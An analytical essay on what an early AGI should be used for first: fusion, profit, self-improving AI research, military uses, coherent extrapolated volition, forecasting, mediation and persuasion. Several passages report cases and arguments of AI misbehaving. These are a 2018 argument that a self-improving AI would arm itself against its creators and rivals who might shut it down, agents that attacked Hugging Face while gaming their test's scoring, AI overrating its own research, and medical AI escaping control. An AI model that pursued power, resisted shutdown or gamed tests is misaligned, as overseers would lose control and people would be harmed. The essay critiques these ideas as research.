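Reasoning matters most at the design stage. For a given shape of plasma (the hot, electrically charged fuel), the power from each cubic metre rises roughly as

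β² × B⁴

where B is the strength of the magnetic field and β is the pressure of the plasma divided by the pressure of the field. Doubling the field at the same β gives 16 times the power, which is why Commonwealth developed unusually strong magnets. An AI system could compare thousands of designs and simulate how heat would leak out of each.

AI can also help control the plasma. In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a controller in simulation and used it to shape the plasma in a real tokamak. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to predict one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead and steer away from it. These systems were narrow, and researchers needed a working tokamak to test them. A digital twin of a new machine will also be partly guesswork until researchers have data from the machine.

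Engineers choosing a wall material for a fusion reactor's chamber are limited more by testing than by reasoning. Fast neutrons knock atoms out of place and make metal swell or turn brittle. No existing facility can bombard samples for years with neutrons of the right energy at the intensity expected in a power station. An AGI could pick the most promising alloys, but somebody would still have to build the test facility. Testing a wall meant to last five years would take five years if the test damaged it at the same rate as the plant would.

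Fuel is another physical limit. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power all year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, while the world's civilian stock is about 25 to 30 kilograms and decays by more than 5 per cent a year. The plant would therefore have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium. Nobody has yet run a complete system that makes as much tritium as it burns.

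After the design is finished, a fusion company still needs permits, superconducting tape, skilled welders, a grid connection and investors willing to wait. Suppose a first plant takes four years to design, five to test materials for and six to build, one after the other. If an AGI did the design work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 15 years to 11.4. To halve the total, people would also have to cut testing and construction from 11 years to about seven.

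An AGI could also eliminate some of those years. Better predictions would mean fewer failed prototypes, and some tests could run during construction. Avoiding a second attempt would probably save the most time. But these gains depend on test facilities and factories, which governments and companies could start building now.

Results in energy research are harder to check than mathematical proofs, because measuring a material takes longer and experts can disagree about what the measurement shows. The final test is simple, since a meter shows whether a power station produces more electricity than it uses, but people can misread the evidence before then. In 2023 researchers reported that an automated laboratory in California had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, from a list that AI had helped to choose. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new.

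Narrow systems can already do much of the simulation and control, so an AGI would add most by connecting the steps. A failed fusion design would mainly waste money, because a plasma that escapes control cools almost at once. Other energy work, such as running the grid, is more dangerous, and the Genesis challenges also cover the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons.

Cheap, clean power could help nearly everyone, but AI companies would be among the first to gain. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems' first commercial plant, about half its planned output. More electricity for data centres would also speed up AI development. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity, mostly because nobody has paid to connect them or install a local supply, and a better reactor would not solve that.

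## Will profit, AI development and military power come first by default?

Medicine, clean energy and safety research compete for computing power with uses that bring its owner money or an advantage over a rival. Selling AI labour, building better AI and gaining military power could all get priority even if nobody argued that they should.

### Earning money

Under the plan Sam Altman described in 2019, the first job of the first AGI would have been to find a business model for OpenAI. Brian Merchant recounts in a report for the AI Now Institute that the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman that spring how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman replied that he had no idea. OpenAI had told investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, but Altman said he really expected this to happen.

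OpenAI earned revenue by selling access to models that few people called AGI, and Anthropic did the same. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 gives the clearest view of the business so far. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

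There is a reasonable case for letting customers choose the first use. They pay for chips that every other use also needs, and they usually notice quickly when an AI model gets their work wrong. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have, so a bank can outbid a malaria clinic. Some benefits are also hard to sell. Early warning of a pandemic protects people whether or not they paid for it, so companies have little reason to provide it.

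### Broad automation or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think AI will also do the most economic good in ordinary work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, they argued that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all overrate research and development (R&D).

Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and another 0.2 to public research, together about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

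They also doubt that AI will automate research before other jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. The other eight required work such as handling tissue samples, running equipment or directing a long study. An AI system that could do all 14 could also do most other jobs, which employ far more people.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, picking one field for an AGI would be an economic mistake, and its owners should instead use it across the economy and let the extra wealth pay for laboratories and hospitals. They advise AI companies to build agents that can use ordinary office software before they build a Nobel-level scientist.

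However, economic output is a poor measure of some of these benefits. A cure that gives a retired person ten more healthy years may add little to output, and the benefit of a project that prevents a catastrophe doesn't appear in the statistics.

The conclusion also assumes that AI labour is plentiful. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at about 0.6, which means that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent. They think the figure for R&D is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. But they also say that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. Suppose an early AGI supplied only enough work to double the research workforce, which would be about 5 per cent of all labour. Output would then rise to

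general work: 1.05^0.6 ≈ 1.03 times its old level

research: 2^0.12 ≈ 1.09 times its old level

The second figure overstates the gain from research, because laboratories also need equipment and discoveries take years to spread. Even half that gain would still exceed the gain from general work. On these numbers, research seems the better use of AGI labour while it is scarce, and broad automation becomes the better use only once it is plentiful.

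A company seeking profit would probably choose the general work anyway. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the value of research goes to people other than those who pay for it. That explains why companies neglect research, and it is the usual argument for governments to fund it, as the US government is doing with the Genesis Mission.

The revenue figures for 2026 support their prediction about what would sell. Full automation of ordinary jobs is further off. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

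### Improving AI first

Someone who cares only about curing disease might still want an AGI to start by improving AI. In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems speeds up the next. Suppose a medical problem needs ten years of an AGI's thinking. If the AGI first spent a year building a successor that thinks twice as fast, the successor would finish in five years, and the cure would arrive after six years instead of ten.

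In general, it pays to improve AI first for d years if

d < T × (1 − 1/s)

where T is the number of years of thinking the problem needs and s is the speed-up. Only thinking counts, though. In the earlier example of a fusion plant, design took four of the 15 years, so doubling its speed would save two years. Anyone who spent three years on better AI first would get the plant a year later. The argument is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for ageing or energy, and it says nothing about whether people could control the faster system.

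Companies have a further reason to do this because their rivals are doing it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

AI can speed up AI research for a while without starting a runaway process. Suppose the first doubling of research ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the delays are 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and the total never reaches four years. If each takes a quarter longer, the delays are 12, 15, 18.75 months and so on, and progress slows down even though AI is helping. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings in the first case, but research ability could grow a lot before then.

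Erdil and Barnett expect the limit to come early, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. They compare it with American manufacturing, where economists estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. In a standard model that gives both inputs equal weight,

research output = (½R^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

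where R is the number of researchers, human or artificial, C is the computing power for experiments, both relative to today, and σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.7 and C fixed, ten times as many researchers would produce 2.4 times as much research, and a hundred times as many would produce 3.7 times as much. Even an unlimited number could never produce more than about five times as much.

If σ were 1 or higher, there would be no such ceiling. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and an estimate for factories is a weak substitute. Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence is poor, and they conclude only that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely. The loop could continue for longer if it included chips, but AI would then also have to speed up chip factories and power stations, which is the broad automation they expect.

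### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". Anthropic uses "leads" for work it grades AL4, which Claude does under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

That is a steep rise, but Anthropic chose the definition, supplied the work and used its own models to rate it. A model may overrate work by another version of itself. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean research moves a quarter faster. Anthropic has found that human review becomes the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

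OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

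Outside evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the judges had already answered the questions their own way. Still, the result fits with Anthropic's alignment experiments, in which agents beat human researchers on problems that, unlike these, came with a score.

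Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI models went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 to nearly all of them 15 months later. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether AI can automate its own research and answered ["Not yet"]. They added that AI will claim otherwise, which is a good reason to distrust its self-ratings.

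### Would a self-improving AI arm itself?

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue in a 2018 book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, that the pursuit of power would also turn an advanced AI into a weapon, whatever its owners first wanted it for.

The argument begins with an AI whose goals cover the whole world, such as making everyone happy. Such goals will conflict with those of other people and systems. The AI's creators might switch it off, a government might attack it, and another team might build a rival. To be sure of reaching its goals, the AI needs a way to defeat or coerce all of them. This is as true of a benevolent AI as of a hostile one, because it can't protect people from a dangerous rival that it can't beat. It may never disarm, since a new enemy could always appear. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, which set out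 to improve workers' lives and spent a vast share of its resources on the military.

How violent this becomes depends on how fast AI improves. If one AI improves much faster than all the others, it might win by hacking and persuasion. If several improve slowly at the same time, each is a threat to the others, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect something like a cold war, with heavier weapons and a risk of sudden escalation.

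To show how close a race could be, they imagine 1,000 teams whose finishing dates fall at random within one year. The average gap between the first two is then

T / (n + 1) = 8,760 hours / 1,001 ≈ 8.8 hours

They give the median gap as about eight hours, but it is really about six. With five teams, the number of leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, the average gap would be two months. Even that is short, and in April 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's best model on hacking tests within the same month. Several roughly equal systems now look more likely than one system far ahead of the rest, and by this argument, having several would lead to a more heavily armed future.

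The premises about what an AI would want are much weaker. Turchin and Denkenberger rely on instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent reach many different goals, that agents will therefore tend to pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim follows from the first only if an AI lacks any such restraint.

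As evidence that an AGI might have some restraint, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said no for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in conversation is poor evidence of how it will act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on much more capable models, which could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. However, the independent evaluators at METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test's scoring worked. They did serious harm, but in pursuit of a much smaller goal than world power.

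In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib disputes the assumption that an AI would improve itself. He argues that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that built it, for the same reasons that AI threatens people. If a paperclip-making AI built a better one and rewarded it for the paperclips the new AI made, the two would compete for steel and the original would lose. An AI that understood this would not improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that AI capabilities will plateau at around human level if the choice is left to AI systems.

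That condition probably fails, because people decide when to train the next model. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a more capable successor because researchers had told it to. Salib also thinks that AI systems could agree among themselves to avoid an arms race, since research in game theory suggests that programs can cooperate more easily than people can. Two systems could try to do this by showing each other their source code, but Turchin and Denkenberger warn that the code could be fake.

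Turchin and Denkenberger also make an argument that doesn't depend on the AI having any goals. An AI that works with its owners, they argue, will advance faster than one that has to escape from them. Owners who want to dominate rivals will give such a system the most freedom to act, and they expect many of those owners to be military. This part seems more plausible, because states already compete in this way. But it hasn't happened as they described. Commercial companies built the leading systems, as they recognised companies were already doing in 2018, and armed forces have become customers. They also observed that militaries rarely fund basic science but get involved quickly once it shows promise, and that has held up better.

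### Does a state have to lead?

Supporters of military priority answer that a country with the strongest AI can protect itself and deter attack, and that a country that falls behind must rely on its rival's goodwill. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review of the research, describes several versions of this case. Harris and Harris argued in 2025 that the US government should back a superintelligence project because private laboratories are too exposed to spies and saboteurs. Helberg wanted the United States to outcompete China by securing its chips, energy and talent and modernising its forces.

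The same exposure to sabotage can be an argument against needing to lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, the others would hack its systems or, in the worst case, bomb its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. A country that is behind can still sabotage a rival if it can find and reach the data centres, so deterrence would depend more on good intelligence and cyber forces than on having the best model.

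A large lead could invite an attack. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a state which expects to lose everything once its rival finishes has a motive to strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Whether a lead makes a country safer therefore depends on whether the weaker side believes the leader would leave it alone.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race between the United States and China is largely a story promoted by Western writers. Chinese officials publicly emphasise modernising the economy and controlling military AI. If Americans act on the story, they may cut corners on safety and give China a reason to race. Official statements are weak evidence of what a government does in secret, so he may be wrong about China's intentions. But his warning about the story's effect doesn't depend on those intentions, because each side can see the other's spending and react to it.

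### What armed forces have done with general models

In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December it opened a version of Google's Gemini to about three million staff, mostly for everyday office work. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but it did not report exactly what Claude did.

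Israel's military use of AI is better known. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had used commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI to sift through intelligence and intercepted messages. In September, Microsoft ended one Israeli military unit's access to some of its services after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls.

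In the sharpest dispute, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a related order stand while it considered the case.

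The government's supporters argued that a company shouldn't decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Anthropic replied that current models aren't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law was written before anyone could analyse a whole population's data at once. Research supports at least the reliability concern. MINT Lab reports that when Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in war games, the models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed on key actions and changed with the wording of the scenario. A human supervisor may not help much, because an officer with too many recommendations to read can end up approving all of them.

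### Where the computing power went

Company accounts give the best evidence of what has come first so far. The table shows estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic divided their computing budgets. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, partly through press reports. One analysis covers OpenAI in 2024, another covers Anthropic in 2025, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI in 2025. The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

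| Company and period | Training, research and internal use | Serving paying customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | about 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |

The remainder in the last row is free access to Claude. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. It was therefore giving up sales while it put about two-thirds of its computing budget into research, training and its own use of Claude. Anthropic put AI development before immediate profit, presumably because it expects better models to earn more later. OpenAI moved in the other direction between 2024 and 2025, so the pattern isn't universal.

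Revenue and AI development also reinforce each other. Customers' money pays for chips to train better models, which attract more customers. In April 2025, Dean's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the leading company would shift its computing power towards automating research by 2027. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it, because "research" covers many kinds of work. Denain and Wu found that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D computing went into the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

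These companies appear to have devoted much less to military work. A full $200 million contract would equal about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. But armed forces can run models on classified networks, and they don't publish how much computing power they use.

The accounts also leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together used less than half. Outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' research budgets went to safety and how much to making models more capable. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides who gets it.

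## Should it first help people reason, agree and settle their values?

Anyone who divides an AGI's time between medicine, safety research and profit has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm a delay would do, and whose interests count. A month spent finding out which field is right could be worth more than a year of excellent work in the wrong one. Some writers therefore want the first AGI to improve those judgements before it does much else.

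The most ambitious version of this idea would have an AI work out what humanity wants and then act on it. More modest versions would have it supply forecasts, check facts and help with negotiations, and leave the decisions to people.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Somebody who knows this and gives him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and "extrapolation" for working out what that is.

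He wanted a superintelligence to do this for all of humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that should make it cautious:

- spread: the person's future wishes are hard to predict
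- muddle: the wishes contradict each other
- distance: the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are today

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would also weigh how strong and clear people's wishes were, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop in a way that everyone could see rather than guess. Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the first version, because they could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

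He took this indirect approach because he thought programmers had no special right to choose everyone's values and would probably choose badly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to seek glorious deaths in battle. CEV would instead let people's extrapolated wishes override its inventors' choices, and even replace CEV itself.

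But somebody still has to decide whose wishes to include. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, which is simple and leaves out nobody who could object. One reader replied that a rich person might want votes weighted by influence, and that a traditionalist might want to include the dead. He also pointed out that equal votes would greatly reduce the power of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

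### Why it became a job for a second AI

Yudkowsky later preferred that the first AGI be task-directed, meaning built for one limited job. Arbital describes CEV as something that everyone in a project might agree to attempt with their second AGI. A CEV system would have to act on its own, without a fixed end point, and its instructions are hard to state. It would have to learn what people mean by phrases such as "extrapolate a person" before anyone could instruct it to do so. Getting all of this right in the first machine smarter than its makers seemed unlikely.

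The programmers would also have to decide whether to check the answer before the AI acted on it. They might catch a disastrous error, but they might also override a good answer because they disliked it, as the Greeks would have rejected a future without battles. Arbital suggests letting one person read the result and say only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the person says no, so that no other information gets out. This would limit the temptation to interfere, but a yes would show only that the answer had convinced one reader.

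Even the method of combining wishes can go badly wrong. In one proposal, the AI would bargain on everyone's behalf, and if the bargaining failed, a randomly chosen person would rule the world. Thomas Cederborg noticed what this does if 1 per cent of people would truly like to create a hell for everybody else. Suppose that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everybody else, the lottery is then worth

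0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is worse than nothing, so they would hand over all the world's resources to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this ruled out the lottery. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

CEV could still be useful as a promise between rival developers. They might agree on a fair procedure while none of them knows the result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment. The promise would be hard to enforce once one developer had a system that could ignore it.

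### Tools that leave the decisions to people

Lukas Finnveden argues for the modest version in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. "Epistemics" here means how people find things out and come to believe them. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly any powerful people want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. His own estimate of the risk would more than halve if they had reasonable beliefs about it.

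That estimate depends on informed people being able to act on what they know. A company could fully understand the danger and still race because its rivals were racing. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, therefore lists tools for coordination alongside tools for finding the truth. The coordination tools include automated negotiation and treaty verification. A third group addresses particular dangers and includes tools for alignment research and pathogen screening.

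They don't think anyone could bring such a tool forward by decades, but a few months might be enough. If a dangerous ability will arrive in 12 months and the matching protection in 14, speeding up the protection by three months reverses the order. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives their criteria for choosing what to speed up. The best candidates are tools for which

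- the gain would come at a crucial time
- it would last, or lead to further gains
- the market would not soon supply the same thing
- the work would do little to speed up AI in general

Negotiation software does well on the last criterion, because better AI doesn't depend on it. Automated alignment research does worse, since it could also help people automate other AI research. Forecasting may not meet the third criterion, because investors already pay for good forecasts, though few would pay to know whether a treaty will hold in ten years.

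These tools would probably need much less computing power than a search for new drugs, so they could come first without displacing much other work. Forethought expects automated research to make them even easier to build, and argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that whoever uses enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly.

### AI forecasters against human ones

Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to measure. Researchers usually use the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

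The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). Its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017. If the superforecasters had known the exact probabilities, a gap of that size would mean the model was typically off by about 13 percentage points (√0.017 ≈ 0.13).

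The institute had expected AI to catch up around November 2026, but by July it had announced that AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. For the system built by Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the difference between the system and the superforecasters. Failing to find a difference is weaker than evidence of equality, and the institute doesn't claim that AI is ahead. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported a similar result for another system, though it called ForecastBench a relatively easy test.

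Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the AI systems are catching up with human performance from that year. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Market prices are a more serious problem. On some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. A system that copied this price would match the market without knowing anything about the event. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark by 11 August and found that, after correcting for the number of statistical tests, none had beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters hadn't either, though they and Cassi came close.

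A different comparison favoured people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals beat the bots by 11.3 points on the site's scale in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Metaculus leaderboard still had the professionals ahead of every individual bot. The quarterly results predate the strongest current models, so they don't refute the claim of parity. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI forecasts are about as good as those of skilled people on short yes-or-no questions, and much cheaper.

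Choosing a first use involves rarer events than ordinary forecasting questions do. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. The first would give ten years without a catastrophe a probability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, and the second would give it 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Ten quiet years would therefore favour the first forecaster by only about 2.6 to one. A good record on ordinary questions is some reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of this risk, but nobody can test the estimate directly before the choice has to be made.

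### Finding common ground

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the statement that would win a vote based on those predicted rankings. The members criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

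The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the statements gave weight to minority views. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and nobody had to live with the outcome. The machine also didn't check whether the opinions it combined had any basis in fact.

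Rival governments and companies have more to lose. Suppose one government would accept a pause in AI development of up to nine months and another insists on at least six. A deal is possible, but neither wants to reveal its limit. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that an AI could process such information in complete confidence and find the overlap.

Each side in a negotiation would still have a reason to lie to an AI mediator. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own price limit, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile deal. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem if the mediator has to rely on what the two sides tell it. An AI could do better by inspecting documents and computers itself, and it might verify a treaty the same way. For example, it could report whether a data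 centre had broken the rules and reveal nothing else. But both governments would first have to trust the AI, and each would suspect a system that the other had built.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that coordination tools can do harm. A small group could use them to seize and keep power. Tools that make promises binding would also make threats binding. People might also use them to commit themselves permanently before they are wise enough to choose well.

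### The same skill can steer people

An adviser that is good at explaining things can also be good at misleading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI persuades people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who could win cash prizes.

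The AI moved people about 14 points more than a conversation on a neutral subject did, and 6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters were then able to practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In another condition, the AI was limited to human speed and length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
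| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When limited to human speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, as the limits cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

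In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Everyone in the study had agreed to take part, and nobody was talking to someone they already trusted. Even if such effects fade, leaders who consulted an AI every day would hear its arguments far more often than these participants did, and a decision made within an hour of one conversation could be hard to reverse.

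One remedy is to slow the AI down, which would remove much of its advantage. But it would also give people less to learn from, and a dishonest persuader has no reason to accept the limit. Giving both sides of a dispute equally good AI might also help, though Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that the companies supplying it could then decide which positions it will argue for.

Finnveden would measure whether an AI is better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Independent evaluators could check whether it tells different audiences contradictory things, and whether people answer factual questions better after talking to it. Groups with opposing politics could each train a system to seek the truth and see whether the systems' answers agree. He would also ban people from paying to have an AI favour them, but he warns that laws against AI falsehoods could become political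 weapons. These checks are much better than trusting one company's AI adviser, although systems trained on the same data could agree because they share a mistake.

They work less well for values, because there is no answer key. Yudkowsky's idea of distance is a partial substitute. By that measure, an adviser stays close to people's own values if they would readily agree with it once it explained its reasoning. The persuasion results weaken that test, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could get people to agree with many different conclusions. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having equally capable AIs argue opposite sides of a moral question, in random order for each person. If people mostly agreed with whichever AI they heard first, their agreement would be weak evidence of what they would want after longer thought.

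## Does the first field of use shape the system's values?

People could more easily trust an AI adviser on questions of value if they knew where its values came from. Batin and colleagues suggested that they come partly from the field in which developers build the system. Medical AI is designed to preserve human lives, they wrote, while military AI is generally designed to destroy them. If an AI keeps its creators' values, an AGI developed from medical AI should be less harmful than one developed from military AI.

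Goertzel has made a similar argument in talks and interviews. He complains that companies and governments use AI mainly for selling, spying, killing and gambling, and he would rather AGI develop from work such as education, medicine and care for the elderly.

### What the claim assumes

"Its creators' values" could mean what the builders personally believe, what their organisation is for, or how they train the system to behave. These often differ, as when doctors work on biological weapons or armies employ medics. Turchin and Denkenberger add that if most teams hold back from launching the first self-improving AI because of the danger, the team that goes ahead probably has a leader who accepts great risks and wants power, whatever its field. If the AI kept that leader's values, using it first in a hospital would not by itself make it safe.

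Batin and colleagues also expected medical AI to lead to brain implants, and then to a network of people who keep upgrading themselves. They thought this would be relatively safe because the network would have its members' values. This argument depends on people being part of the system rather than on medicine's aim of helping people, so it would apply equally to soldiers with implants.

They named two ways in which medical AI could be more dangerous than military AI. It could lead to neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain and is, in their view, dangerous. People might also control it less tightly than a military system, which could allow it to start improving itself and escape their control. They did not estimate how likely either was.

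### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Batin and colleagues wrote that medical AI may be safer than military AI if there are exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But it seems that medical AI may be safer even if the thesis has no exceptions.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, while the claim about medicine is about which minds a particular kind of training tends to produce:

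P(harmful goals | developed in medicine) < P(harmful goals | developed for war)

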